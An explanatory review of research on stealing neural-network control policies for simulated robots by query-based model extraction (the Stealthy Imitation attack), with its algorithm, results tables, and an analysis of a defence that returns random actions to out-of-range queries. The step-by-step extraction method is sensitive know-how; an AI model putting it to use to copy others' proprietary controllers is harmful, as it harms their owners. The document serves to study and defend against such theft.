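# Protecting a control policy from being copied by answering out-of-range queries with random actions

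## Control policies, model extraction and the secrecy of the input range

A control policy is a function that turns measurements of a machine into commands for that machine. A simple thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. The policies discussed here are neural networks, which engineers usually train by reinforcement learning. In this method, an algorithm tries out actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts the network to increase its total reward. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) lists commercial cooling systems, the throttle valve of a combustion engine and a mobile robot among the machines controlled this way. Building a good policy takes expertise, an accurate simulator and tests on real hardware, so a competitor would have reason to copy an existing one.

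Anyone who can send inputs to a network and read its outputs can use these examples to train a second network that behaves much like the first, so a competitor does not need the original file. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. Zhuang and colleagues showed in simulation that it can work on control policies even when the attacker does not know what inputs the policy normally receives. They also proposed a defence in which the policy returns a random action when an input lies outside the range that the owner accepts as valid.

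One reason to protect a policy is commercial. In a dissertation that includes the same work, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, Zhuang (2025) argues that companies selling AI through cloud services or embedded software lose the value of a model that others can easily copy. The dissertation came out of Bosch's industrial PhD programme, and Bosch AIShield, the company's AI-security venture, helped fund the 2024 paper. An attacker can also use a copy to practise sabotage in private. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Behzadan and Hsu trained an imitation of a policy, found small input changes that misled it, and showed that these changes also misled the original.

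### One controller and its inputs

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test task. At each time step, its policy receives a state made up of 11 numbers: the height of the torso in metres, four angles in radians, two velocities in metres per second and four rates of rotation in radians per second. The policy returns an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The robot moves, the sensors produce a new state, and the cycle repeats. In the experiments of Zhuang and colleagues, the trained policy has no randomness of its own, so the same state always yields the same action.

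The owner can set a minimum and maximum acceptable value for each component of the state. These intervals make up the valid input range, an 11-dimensional box defined by 22 numbers. An out-of-range query is an input with at least one component outside its interval.

The state distribution describes how often the policy encounters each state when it runs in its real environment. It is more specific than the input range, which is a box containing many states that a hopping robot never reaches, such as one with every joint at its limit and every velocity at its maximum. An attacker who knows the range still does not know which parts of it the policy encounters in operation.

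### How queries become a copy

The attacker picks some states, sends them to the deployed policy (the victim policy) and records the action it returns for each. Each answer gives one training example, with the state as the input and the victim's action as the label. The attacker then trains a new network to predict the labels from the inputs. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is called behavioural cloning in robotics. It requires no reward or simulator. Queries are the main resource the attack uses, and the number the attacker may send is called the query budget.

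The attacker wants a copy that performs well, and the usual measure of that is the return ratio: the copy's average total reward in the environment divided by the victim's. An attacker without the environment cannot compute it. What the attacker can compute is the average disagreement between copy and victim on the states that went into the queries:

average of L(π_victim(s), π_copy(s)) over the states s that the attacker chose,

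where π(s) is the action that a policy returns for state s and L is some measure of the distance between two actions. The two quantities can come apart badly. A copy may agree with the victim almost perfectly on states that no robot ever reaches and still fall over on its first hop. Small errors also compound, since a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unusual state, where the copy may be less accurate again. So the choice of queries decides a good deal.

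### Why pixels have a public range and sensors may not

Choosing valid queries is comparatively easy for an attacker copying an image classifier, because the range of pixel values in a standard image file is well known: whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker can send public photographs, random noise or images generated by another neural network, all of which are valid inputs. Zhuang and colleagues therefore exclude policies with image inputs from their study.

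A controller has no such common format. Each component of its state has its own meaning and scale, and an attacker who guesses the scales wrongly can end up with very few queries in range. Suppose an attacker guesses a box for Hopper that contains the true one but is twice as wide in each of its 11 components, and draws queries evenly from it. The share that falls inside the true box is 1 in 2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, so about 2,400 out of five million queries are in range. If the guess is ten times too wide in every component, the share is 1 in 100 billion. An attacker may still learn something from the other queries, because an unprotected network returns an action for any input, but most of the queries describe states that the robot will never reach.

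How secret the input range is depends on the controller. Anyone who knows that the third number is a joint angle or the seventh a coolant temperature can work out much of the range from physics and data sheets. Many engineers also rescale sensor readings before they reach the network, so that each component has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the interface expects rescaled values, the units are hidden, but the range is easy to guess.

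An easy guess can also be right by luck. Zhuang and colleagues score an attacker's estimate by its KL divergence from the true state distribution. This is the average, over the states the victim really meets, of the logarithm of a ratio: the state's true likelihood divided by its likelihood under the estimate. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. On their simulated robot-arm tasks, a very simple estimate, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every component, already had a very small KL divergence, so keeping the input scale secret gave those arms very little protection. They had to start from a deliberately worse guess to leave the attack room to improve.

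### What the attacker knows

The threat model of Zhuang and colleagues, meaning their assumptions about the attacker, is austere. The attacker can send any state and read the action that comes back, up to the query budget. The attacker does not know:

- the victim's network architecture or the algorithm that trained it;
- the environment, including where the machine starts, how its state changes after an action, and what earns reward;
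- what any component of the input or output means;
- the valid input range or the state distribution;
- how the policy scored the actions that it did not choose.

They think this realistic in two situations.

One case is a networked policy that the attacker does not own. This requires somebody to have put the policy behind an interface that accepts states from outside. A typical controller reads its own sensors, so an outsider who wants to feed it an invented state has to get between the sensors and the controller. Some robots are badly secured, however. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy research on robots that use large pretrained models, describes findings by DeMarinis and colleagues on the Robot Operating System, a widely used toolkit that passes messages between a robot's parts. Where the toolkit's coordinating server was open to the internet, it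 often had no authentication. A remote attacker could list the robot's data channels, identify its sensors and actuators, read the data streams and publish commands.

That makes unauthorised access plausible, but it weakens the rest of the threat model. Someone who can read the sensor stream can learn the usual range by watching, and has little need to infer it from the policy's actions. The threat model fits a narrower case, in which the attacker finds an endpoint that takes one list of numbers and returns another, with no documentation and no visible traffic. An example is a cloud control service that the attacker reaches with a stolen password. This could happen, but Zhuang and colleagues cite no incident. They call their scenarios common on the grounds that the Internet of Things is spreading.

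In the other situation, the attacker could use the environment but prefers not to because of the time, the cost, or the risk of detection or damage. These are plausible reasons not to train a copy on the real machine, since a half-trained policy controlling an engine may wreck it. They explain much less well why the attacker wouldn't know the input range. Someone who has the machine can often let the original policy run as usual and log the sensors, and ten minutes of logging at 50 readings a second yields 30,000 genuine states. The threat model therefore requires an attacker who can query the policy but never observes it controlling the machine.

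Whether the attacker knows the input range matters more for the defence than for the attack. An attack that succeeds with very little knowledge should only do better with more, so assuming little knowledge makes that result stronger. A defence that relies on the attacker not knowing the range may fail against someone who has learned it from ten minutes of logged data.

### Four replies to an invalid input

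Suppose the valid interval for Hopper's torso angle is −0.2 to 0.2 radians, and a query gives an angle of 3 radians with ordinary values for the other inputs. The owner can choose from at least four kinds of reply.

| Reply | What the attacker receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | Whatever the network computes for the invalid state | The network's action for an angle of 3 |
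| Refusal | An error message, or nothing | No action |
| Output for the nearest valid input | The network's action after each out-of-range component moves to the closer end of its interval | The action for an angle of 0.2, with the other ten numbers unchanged |
| Random action | A draw in which every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely for each component | Three numbers unrelated to the query |

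If the owner does nothing, the policy answers an out-of-range query with its ordinary output, because a neural network has no built-in check on its inputs. Another option is to answer with the output for the nearest in-range input, which engineers call clamping.

Zhuang and colleagues propose answering out-of-range queries with random actions. The policy's owner knows the valid range and the attacker does not, so the owner can identify invalid queries and spoil the answers to them. The researchers argue that ignoring those queries would leak information about the range.

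Zhuang and colleagues worry that refusing out-of-range queries would allow range tests, in which an attacker learns from the answers whether an input is in range. Their random action is one kind of misleading answer, a deliberately wrong output that a defender gives to a query it takes for an attack. Any such defence can raise a false alarm by treating a legitimate input as invalid. They hold that their version does not make the policy less useful, because valid queries still receive the correct action. This is true by construction as long as the input range contains every state that a legitimate user will ever send.

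They tested the random-action defense on three simulated tasks. In each, it kept the attacker's estimate of the state distribution from improving and held the copy's return ratio to 7% or less. They argue against refusing out-of-range queries, but their results table compares the defense only with an undefended policy, not with refusal or clamping.

### How much attention policy extraction gets

Wu and colleagues reviewed attacks, mainly from 2021 to 2025, on policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, and write that extraction attacks on these policies "remain limited". They say that methods from supervised learning transfer poorly because a deployed policy usually returns only an action, without the confidence scores that a classifier may reveal, and because isolated queries do not capture how one decision leads to the next.

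Three of the 24 entries in Wu and colleagues' summary table concern copying a policy. They are the experiment by Behzadan and Hsu, an attack by Chen and colleagues that learns from recordings of the victim acting in its environment, and the paper by Zhuang and colleagues. That last paper had already cited the other two, so the survey adds no newer work on copying. Most attacks in the table interfere with the state that a policy receives, and others corrupt its rewards or actions. Wu and colleagues are also a little careless about copying. They class it as an attack that alters a model's structure or parameters, although it leaves the victim unchanged, and they list the wrong training algorithms for the 2024 experiments. Their five families of defence, none of them named after extraction, are adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, adversarial detection and defensive distillation.

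The newer review by Gong and colleagues covers 96 papers up to June 2026 and does not include model extraction among its risk categories. The closest category is membership inference, in which an attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular example was in its training data. Most of the work on the models themselves is about making robots misbehave through poisoned training data, misleading instructions or doctored scenes.

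A thin literature is poor evidence that policy theft is rare, since a copied policy keeps running as before and its owner may never find out. The defence may also not apply widely, because many of the robots in that review work from camera images and written instructions, and the camera images, at least, have no secret range to protect.

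## Simulations of copying a policy without knowing its input range

Stealthy Imitation describes an attack of the same name. The attacker guesses which states the policy normally receives, trains a copy on states drawn from that guess, and uses the copy's mistakes to improve the guess. The attacker can judge whether the guess is improving only by how hard the policy's answers are to imitate.

### Why hard states are probably real ones

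During training, a policy learns fine distinctions among the states its machine reaches. For example, a hopping robot may have to reverse its knee torque when its torso tips by a few hundredths of a radian. The policy isn't trained on states such as a torso spinning at 400 radians per second. Zhuang and colleagues expect its response there to be simple, and another network can learn a simple response from few examples. So if the victim's responses to a batch of states are hard to imitate, those states are probably near the ones it meets in operation.

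The design of the victim networks gives some reason to believe this. They consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the raw output is a function made up of linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, only one piece remains, and the raw output usually rises or falls steadily along it. The hyperbolic tangent then squeezes the raw output into the interval from −1 to 1. Far from the training data, the action therefore tends to sit at one of its limits, whatever the exact state.

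*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) provides independent evidence that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. That constant is often close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. The paper starts from the behaviour of classifiers, and for a controller the finding would suggest a middling action rather than full torque. The difference hardly matters to the attacker, since a constant is easy to copy whatever its value.

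Both arguments concern states far from the training data. A network's output may still be complicated just outside the region that data covers, so the premise needed a test. The test follows the main results below.

### One round of the attack

The attacker describes the guess with a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each component of the state. Each curve has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the attacker starts with μ = 0 and σ = 1 throughout. A round then has four steps:

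1. Draw states from the current Gaussians, send them to the victim and record its actions.
2. Train the copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
3. Train a discriminator, a network that receives a state and an action and estimates whether the action came from the copy or from the victim.
4. Give more weight to the states where the discriminator recognises the victim's action, and compute a new μ and σ from the weighted states.

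The cloning step uses the Huber loss. For a victim's action a* and a copy's action â, it is

½(â − a*)² if |â − a*| < 1, and |â − a*| − ½ otherwise.

The loss grows with the square of the error when errors are small, as in ordinary regression, but only linearly when they are large, so a few large errors do not dominate the training. An error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.02, and an error of 1.5 gives a loss of 1.

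The discriminator outputs a number R(s, a) between 0 and 1. The attacker trains it towards 1 on the copy's actions and towards 0 on the victim's, by minimising

average of −log R(s, â) + average of −log(1 − R(s, a*)).

Each queried state then gets a weight, which Zhuang and colleagues call the proxy reward:

r(s) = −log R(s, a*).

The weight depends on the discriminator's output, not on the reward that the victim earns in its environment. If the discriminator misclassifies the victim's action as the copy's and outputs 0.9, the weight is about 0.11. If it correctly classifies the action as the victim's and outputs 0.1, the weight is about 2.30, roughly 22 times as much. The idea comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses a discriminator's outputs to train the copy, but here the outputs are used to move the queries.

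The new mean and variance of each component are weighted averages over the queried states:

μ′ = Σ r(s)·s / Σ r(s)

σ′² = Σ r(s)·(s − μ′)² / Σ r(s)

For a state with a single component, three queries at −2, 0 and 4 might have weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weights add up to 1, so the new mean is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.2. The variance is 0.1 × 17.64 + 0.3 × 4.84 + 0.6 × 3.24 = 5.16, so the standard deviation is about 2.27. Without the weights, the mean would have been 0.67. The copy was least accurate at 4, so the next batch of queries shifts toward 4.

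If the copy were equally good everywhere, the discriminator would do no better than chance. Every state would get about the same weight, and the estimate would change only through sampling noise. The attacker makes progress only because the victim is harder to imitate in some states than in others, and random answers to out-of-range queries can disrupt this difference.

### Pruning, and choosing which estimate to keep

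Before training the discriminator, the attacker discards every pair in which any component of the victim's action equals 1 or −1. Zhuang and colleagues reason that most control systems avoid extreme actions, which can make a machine unstable, and that a value at the limit usually means the hyperbolic tangent has saturated. The attacker also leaves the discarded states out of the new mean and variance. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, the function rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 9, so this step catches only very strong saturation. The attacker could still discard real states if the controller legitimately runs its motors at full power much of the time.

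The number of queries in a round is 100,000 times the average standard deviation, with a minimum of 100,000. The copy needs more examples to learn the policy over a wider estimated input range, and without them its errors would partly reflect too little data.

The estimate does not improve in every round, so the attacker also needs a way to tell which round's estimate was best. In each round, a second copy, the distribution evaluator, starts again from random weights and trains on a fixed number of queries, 100,000. The attacker then measures the evaluator's Huber loss on queries held back from training (the validation loss) and keeps the estimate with the highest loss, because the attack assumes that a high loss is a sign of real states. Resetting the weights and fixing the number of queries keep the loss from also depending on how long the network had already trained and how many queries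 the round contained.

When the search budget runs out, the attacker uses a reserve of one million queries on states drawn from the best estimate. It then trains a new network, the final copy, on the answers to these queries and the answers from the round that produced the estimate.

Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time to test their effects. Weighting states directly by the copy's loss, without a discriminator, reduced the divergence less efficiently. Letting the evaluator's data vary with the spread made the attacker choose worse estimates. Pruning made the search steadier. With a fixed number of queries for training the copy, the Hopper estimate drifted away from the true value and the return ratio fell considerably.

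### Results on three simulated robots

The main experiments used Hopper and two other tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, the two-legged walker Walker2D and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. The policies for these two each receive 17 numbers and return six. Zhuang and colleagues trained the victim policies with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave the attacker up to 50 million queries and repeated the attack with five random seeds, each time averaging the return ratio over eight episodes.

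| Queries (millions) | Hopper: divergence | Hopper: return ratio | Walker2D: divergence | Walker2D: return ratio | HalfCheetah: divergence | HalfCheetah: return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 | 6% | 3.87 | 3% | 19.55 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.51 | 55% ± 34 | 4.23 | 32% ± 26 | 21.44 | 31% ± 7 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 98% ± 1 | 3.62 | 36% ± 23 | 18.07 | 40% ± 8 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 96% ± 1 | 1.12 | 97% ± 1 | 8.83 | 40% ± 3 |
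| 20 | 0.51 | 97% ± 1 | 0.55 | 99% ± 4 | 5.90 | 50% ± 17 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 97% ± 2 | 0.68 | 97% ± 6 | 4.74 | 64% ± 12 |

The table gives the KL divergence from a Gaussian fitted to a million real states, ignoring correlations between components. If a component's spread is right and its mean is off by z standard deviations, its divergence is z²/2. In a later experiment, Zhuang and colleagues started every component three standard deviations off and reported 4.5, which is 3²/2, so their figures must be averages per component. Hopper's final 0.51 is therefore about as bad as being one standard deviation off in every component, and HalfCheetah's 4.74 is about as bad as being three standard deviations off.

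The attack worked almost completely on Hopper with five million queries and on Walker2D with ten million. It ran within two hours on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, whereas training the original policies had taken about 12 hours for Hopper and up to two days for Walker2D. The two-hour figure assumes that the victim policy responds as fast as the attacker can send queries. With a physical controller that accepts 50 states a second, five million queries would take about 28 hours and 50 million would take more than 11 days, which gives the controller's owner some time to notice.

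HalfCheetah was harder to copy. Its copies reached 66% of the victim's return after 25 million queries and 64% after 50 million, so the second 25 million brought no visible improvement. The attacker's starting guess probably explains much of this. A Gaussian that is ten times too wide adds only about 1.8 to a component's divergence, but one that is ten times too narrow adds about 47. The starting divergence of 19.55 therefore suggests that some of HalfCheetah's inputs vary far more than the attacker's initial standard deviation of 1. The attacker reduced the divergence by about three quarters, but its estimate was still far from the true distribution.

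Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far off the first guess can be before the attack fails. Their rule for the number of queries suggests one practical limit. Suppose one of 11 components has a standard deviation of 1,000, perhaps because it is a pressure in pascals, and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Once the estimate is right, the average standard deviation is about 92, and a single round takes more than nine million queries. A budget of 50 million would then allow about five rounds. An attacker could try other starting scales or change the rule, but the published procedure depends on the inputs happening to have convenient units.

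### Simpler attacks, and a different network

An attacker could skip the search and draw all queries from one fixed Gaussian. Zhuang and colleagues tried this with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100. After five million queries on Hopper, the best of these copies, made with a standard deviation of 10, reached 70% of the victim's return, against 97% for Stealthy Imitation. With larger budgets, the same setting soon fell below 25%. A standard deviation of 1 gave a promising Hopper copy at 35 million queries but did worse at other budgets. A fixed Gaussian sometimes produced a good enough copy, but an attacker without access to the environment could not have known which copy to trust.

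The other comparison was with data-free model extraction, which copies image classifiers by using a network to generate inputs on which the copy and the victim disagree. Zhuang and colleagues adapted it to controllers in several ways, including scaling its queries up by factors of 10 and 100, and every version produced a poor copy. They argue that this happened because a generator can find almost endless points of disagreement without leaving the region where it starts. Stealthy Imitation scores whole regions instead. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was designed for a known input range, but no attack existed for this exact situation.

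Under the threat model, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. But in the main experiments, the copies had almost the same architecture as the victims, with three layers of 256 units. Zhuang and colleagues therefore tried copies with four, six and ten layers, and copies with 128 units per layer. The search for the state distribution changed little, although on Walker2D the evaluator did not reliably keep a good estimate. Return ratios varied more, even where the estimate was good. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to small errors compounding.

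### Does a high loss mean a good estimate?

To test the premise directly, Zhuang and colleagues made 600 artificial estimates for each robot. They kept the correct standard deviations but shifted the mean of every component by a random amount, up to four standard deviations in either direction. For each estimate, they collected 100,000 answers from the victim, trained a new copy with one pass through the data, and measured its validation loss. They then ranked the estimates by loss and by divergence and compared the rankings.

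The rank correlation was −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for HalfCheetah. A value of −1 would mean that the loss fell every time the divergence rose, and zero would mean no such trend. With 600 estimates per robot, chance is very unlikely to explain these correlations. For these policies, states closer to the real ones were harder to imitate.

However, every artificial estimate in the test had the correct spread, whereas a real attacker must find both the spread and the mean. A wide estimate may produce a high loss simply because the same 100,000 queries cover a larger region more thinly. If so, the evaluator could rank an estimate that is too wide above a more accurate one. A strong correlation across all 600 estimates also doesn't guarantee that the best estimate has the highest loss.

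In the main results for Walker2D, the average divergence of the estimate chosen by the evaluator rose from 0.55 at 20 million queries to 0.68 at 35 million. In at least some runs, the attacker must have replaced a better estimate with a worse one because the worse one had a higher loss. This did little damage to the copy, whose return ratio stayed between 94% and 98% from 25 million queries on. However, an attacker who searches for longer can end up with a worse estimate and have no way of noticing.

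### A simulated arm with downloaded policies

Zhuang and colleagues also attacked three policies that other people had trained and shared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each controls a simulation of the Franka Emika Panda, a commercial robot arm. The arm moves its hand to a target in PandaReach, carries an object to a target in PandaPickAndPlace, and pushes an object so that it slides to a target in PandaSlide. These policies were trained with truncated quantile critics instead of soft actor-critic, so the experiment tests whether the attack depends on soft actor-critic. They describe the attack as stealing a "real-world robot policy", but the experiment didn't use a physical robot.

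For the arms, they deliberately started from a poor guess that put every mean three standard deviations off, but they used the true standard deviations, which a real attacker would not know. Scores in these tasks run from −50 to 0, so a score of −50 counts as a return ratio of zero. The table gives results after 50 million queries, with either one or three million of them held back for training the final copy.

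| Task | Inputs | Divergence (1M / 3M reserved) | Return ratio, 1M reserved | Return ratio, 3M reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaReach | 12 | 2.20 / 2.24 | 100% | 100% |
| PandaPickAndPlace | 25 | 2.48 / 1.91 | 41% ± 11 | 80% ± 9 |
| PandaSlide | 24 | 1.05 / 1.30 | 21% ± 4 | 23% ± 4 |

PandaSlide had the worst copy, even though its estimate of the states was the best. The victim's return averaged −12, and a return ratio of 21% puts the copy at about −42. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this is because the arm pushes the object at the start and then waits while it slides, so the action hardly matters in most of the states the policy encounters. A copy trained on typical states therefore learns mainly how to wait. In PandaReach, by contrast, the copy was nearly perfect although the estimate was still about two standard deviations off.

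This is hard to explain if the state distribution is all an attacker needs to know. The distribution only gives how often each state occurs, and a rare state can decide whether the task succeeds. If a controller does its important work in a few moments, that alone gives its owner some protection. An attacker could look for those moments, but this attack has no way to do so.

On PandaPickAndPlace, copies made with one million queries in reserve reached a return ratio of 70% after a total of ten million queries but only 41% after 50 million. The estimated distribution had stopped changing by ten million, so the extra queries did not help the attacker. Zhuang and colleagues do not explain why the copies became worse. With three million queries in reserve, the return ratio stayed between 73% and 81% from ten million total queries on. For this task, the attacker would have done better to stop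 searching early and use more queries for the final copy.

### Giving the attacker the answer

The effect of keeping the state distribution secret is easier to judge by comparison with an attacker who knows it. Zhuang and colleagues gave the attacker this distribution at the outset and trained copies by behavioural cloning alone, without any search. They supplied the distribution in five forms. Two were Gaussians fitted to the real states, one treating the components as independent and the other including how they vary together. Two were smoothed versions of the recorded data, with and without those relationships, and the last was the recorded states themselves.

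In the reported simulations, copying succeeded even with the crudest version of the secret, a Gaussian with independent components. This is a little surprising, because the components of a real state are strongly related. A robot's gait links its joint angles and velocities, so independent draws produce many combinations that the robot would never reach. The copies evidently learned enough from these draws anyway. For Hopper, this version of the secret consists of 11 means and 11 standard deviations.

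Modeling correlations between the input variables did not help an attacker who had to discover them. When Zhuang and colleagues ran the full search with a Gaussian that could represent correlations, the return ratios were sometimes lower and varied more. For Hopper, such a Gaussian has 77 parameters to estimate instead of 22, which makes the search harder.

The query counts give a rough measure of how much protection comes from keeping the input distribution secret. For Hopper, the copies were nearly perfect after five million queries. About one million of those went into training the final copy, so the attacker needed around four million extra queries because it didn't know the distribution. The same calculation gives about nine million for Walker2D. For HalfCheetah, 49 million queries of searching did not find a good estimate of the distribution, so secrecy gave much more protection there.

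Once an attacker has estimated the policy's input range, the owner cannot easily make it secret again. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the estimate remains useful after the owner updates the policy, as long as the distribution of training states stays the same. An attacker who has found Hopper's typical states could copy a later version with plain supervised learning. The estimate may also reveal what kinds of sensor the machine has and how its engineers process the readings.

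Zhuang and colleagues also tested supplying a distorted version of the distribution. They either multiplied all the standard deviations by a common factor or shifted the means from their true values, and trained each copy on a million queries. Small errors in the standard deviations harmed the copy less than errors in the means.

A simplified calculation for an 11-component state shows why. Suppose the components are independent, and count the queries that land in the region that matters most, within one standard deviation of the true mean in every component. With a perfect estimate, about 15,000 of a million queries do. If every standard deviation is twice too large, about 26 do. If the standard deviations are right but every mean is off by two standard deviations, the expected number is roughly 0.0015, so almost certainly none do.

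These tests concern the state distribution, which contains more information than the input range. An attacker who learns that a component runs from 0 to 10 might take the midpoint, 5, as the mean. If the machine spends nearly all its time around 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, that guess is six standard deviations off. Knowing the range would still give the attacker the right units and a sensible place to start searching. Zhuang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows only the range, so their results do not show how much protection would remain if only the range leaked.

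## Simulations of the random-action defence

The Stealthy Imitation attack needs a genuine answer to every query, even one about a state that the machine could never reach. Answers about unreachable states are usually easy to imitate, and the attacker takes this as a sign to query other states. Zhuang and colleagues propose replacing those answers with random actions, which no network can learn to predict.

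### The decision rule

For each component i of the state, the owner notes the smallest value mᵢ and the largest value Mᵢ that occurred while the policy was training. The defended policy then handles a query s as follows:

- If mᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every component i, it returns its ordinary action, π_victim(s).
- Otherwise, it returns (u₁, …, u_k), where each uⱼ is a fresh random draw from −1 to 1, with all values equally likely.

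Here k is the number of components in an action. A Hopper query with a torso angle of 3 radians might return (0.41, −0.87, 0.12) the first time and three unrelated numbers the next. An attacker who repeats queries could notice this, but Stealthy Imitation does not repeat them.

The rule needs only 22 comparisons per query for Hopper and 34 for the other two robots, and the owner does not have to retrain the network. It also needs no record of earlier queries and no judgement about who is sending them. Zhuang classes it as a defence that alters the model's answers, rather than one that tries to detect a stealing attack.

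Taking the range from training probably makes the box wide, because a robot that is still learning falls over a lot, often in odd ways, and the most extreme value it produces for each component sets that component's limit. More training can widen the box but never narrow it. A wide box makes false alarms rarer but gives the attacker more genuine answers. Because the rule checks each component separately, it also lets through impossible combinations of individually acceptable values.

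### One bad component spoils the query

A query gets a genuine answer only if all its components are in range. The attacker draws each component independently, so the probabilities multiply. If each component has a 90% chance of being in range, a query with 11 components has a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of getting a genuine answer, and a query with 17 has a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷). At 50% per component, the chances are about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 131,000.

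A few components with narrow ranges are enough to put nearly all of an attacker's queries out of range. Suppose Hopper's torso angle ranged from −0.2 to 0.2 radians in training and its height from 0.7 to 1.5 metres. The attacker starts by drawing every component from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the angles and 18% of the heights are then in range, so both are in range in just under 3% of queries. Even if the other nine components were always in range, about 97,000 of the first 100,000 answers would be random.

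These ranges are illustrative, but the same thing will happen whenever a component's real range is narrow compared with the attacker's guess or lies far from it. More sensors help the owner, because each extra component adds a range that the attacker could guess wrong.

### Results after 50 million queries

Zhuang and colleagues tested the rule on the three MuJoCo robots. They let the attacker use the full budget of 50 million queries, once against the ordinary policy and once against the defended one.

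| Task | Change in KL divergence, no defence | Change in KL divergence, with defence | Return ratio, no defence | Return ratio, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −83% | +6% | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | −83% | +7% | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | −75% | +9% | 47% | 4% |

The change in divergence is the final value minus the initial value, divided by the initial value. It is negative if the attacker's final estimate is closer to the true state distribution than the first guess was, and positive if it is further away. The 101% for Walker2D means the copy scored slightly better than the victim, which can easily happen when the score is an average over eight episodes.

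The increases in divergence are small. The attacker always starts from the same guess, so the starting divergences should match those in the undefended experiments. In that case, divergence rose from 2.68 to about 2.84 for Hopper, from 3.87 to about 4.14 for Walker2D and from 19.55 to about 21.3 for HalfCheetah. After 50 million queries, the attacker's estimate of the states was slightly worse than its initial guess.

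The copies performed about as poorly as the attacker's untrained networks, which had return ratios of 6% on Hopper, 3% on Walker2D and 0% on HalfCheetah.

### A bad estimate is only part of the reason

According to Zhuang, the defence makes it harder for the attacker to approximate the victim's state distribution, which lowers the copy's return. This is probably right, but the undefended experiments suggest that another factor also contributes.

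After two million queries without the defence, the attacker's estimates were about as bad as they were after 50 million queries with it, but the copies made without the defence were much better. The next table compares the undefended averages with the defended results at those points.

| Task | No defence, 2 million queries: change in divergence | No defence, 2 million queries: return ratio | Defence, 50 million queries: change in divergence | Defence, 50 million queries: return ratio |
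|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −6% | 55% | +6% | 0% |
| Walker2D | +9% | 32% | +7% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | +10% | 31% | +9% | 4% |

In HalfCheetah, the clearest case, the two estimates were almost equally far from the truth, but the undefended copy reached 31% of the victim's return and the defended copy 4%. The Hopper and Walker2D averages cover runs that differed widely, and some of those runs may have had much better estimates than others. Even so, a bad estimate alone does not seem enough to reduce a copy's return to nothing.

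An undefended policy's answers to unrealistic states probably still help train the copy, because the network's output just outside the valid range often continues the pattern inside it. The defence replaces this information with noise, so the attacker's search for realistic states fails and the final copy then learns from bad examples.

### How random answers disrupt the search

The rest of the explanation follows from the attack's algorithm. It is a derivation, and Zhuang and colleagues did not test its steps separately.

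Start with the distribution evaluator, whose loss the attacker uses to choose between estimates. When an answer is a random draw between −1 and 1, the state carries no information about it. The best the evaluator can do is always predict 0, the middle of the interval. The error is then never larger than 1, so the Huber loss is half the squared error. The average of u² over the interval is 1/3, and the expected loss is therefore

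½ × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.167, for each action component.

More data or a bigger network cannot reduce this figure. To do equally badly on genuine answers, the evaluator would need a typical error of about 0.58 in every component, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1.

Now suppose that a fraction q of the queries is out of range and that the evaluator has an average loss of ℓ on the rest. Its overall loss is roughly

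q/6 + (1 − q)ℓ.

If ℓ is below 1/6, the loss rises as more queries fall outside the range. The attacker keeps the estimate with the highest loss, which favours unrealistic states when the defence is in place.

For example, if ℓ is 0.02, a good estimate of the true distribution that puts 3% of its queries out of range has a loss of about 0.024, while a poor one that puts 97% out of range has a loss of about 0.162. The attacker would keep the poor estimate, so even a lucky guess at the true distribution would not help much.

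This depends on ℓ being below 1/6, which is not guaranteed. The evaluator makes a single pass through at most 100,000 examples, in batches of 1,024, so it updates its weights fewer than 100 times. A victim that switches rapidly between full torque in opposite directions could still be hard to imitate after so little training. For such a policy, always predicting 0 could leave a loss close to 1/2, three times the loss for random answers. The evaluator might then still favour real states.

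Zhuang and colleagues ranked 600 artificial estimates for each robot and found that the loss fell as the divergence rose. Repeating the ranking with the defence switched on would show whether this relationship weakens or reverses.

### The discriminator and the pruning step

The discriminator also stops being a useful guide, because the defended policy's random actions are very easy to recognise. Outside the range, a trained copy predicts something close to 0 for every component, while the defended policy's answers are spread over the whole interval. The chance that a random action has every component within 0.1 of zero is 1 in 1,000 for Hopper, which has three components, and 1 in a million for the other two robots, which have six.

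The attacker gives more weight to states where the discriminator recognises the victim. An output of 0.1 at an out-of-range state gives a weight of 2.30. At a valid state where the copy is already accurate, the discriminator does little better than chance, and an output of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.69. The out-of-range state counts more than three times as much, so the next estimate moves towards states the attacker should avoid.

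Pruning doesn't correct this. A random draw is almost never exactly 1 or −1, so pruning leaves nearly all the random answers in place, though it can remove genuine answers at full torque.

### A stalled search or a misled one?

The reported divergences rose by only 6% to 9%, so the attacker's search seems to have made no progress, rather than moving its estimate rapidly away from the valid range as all this might suggest.

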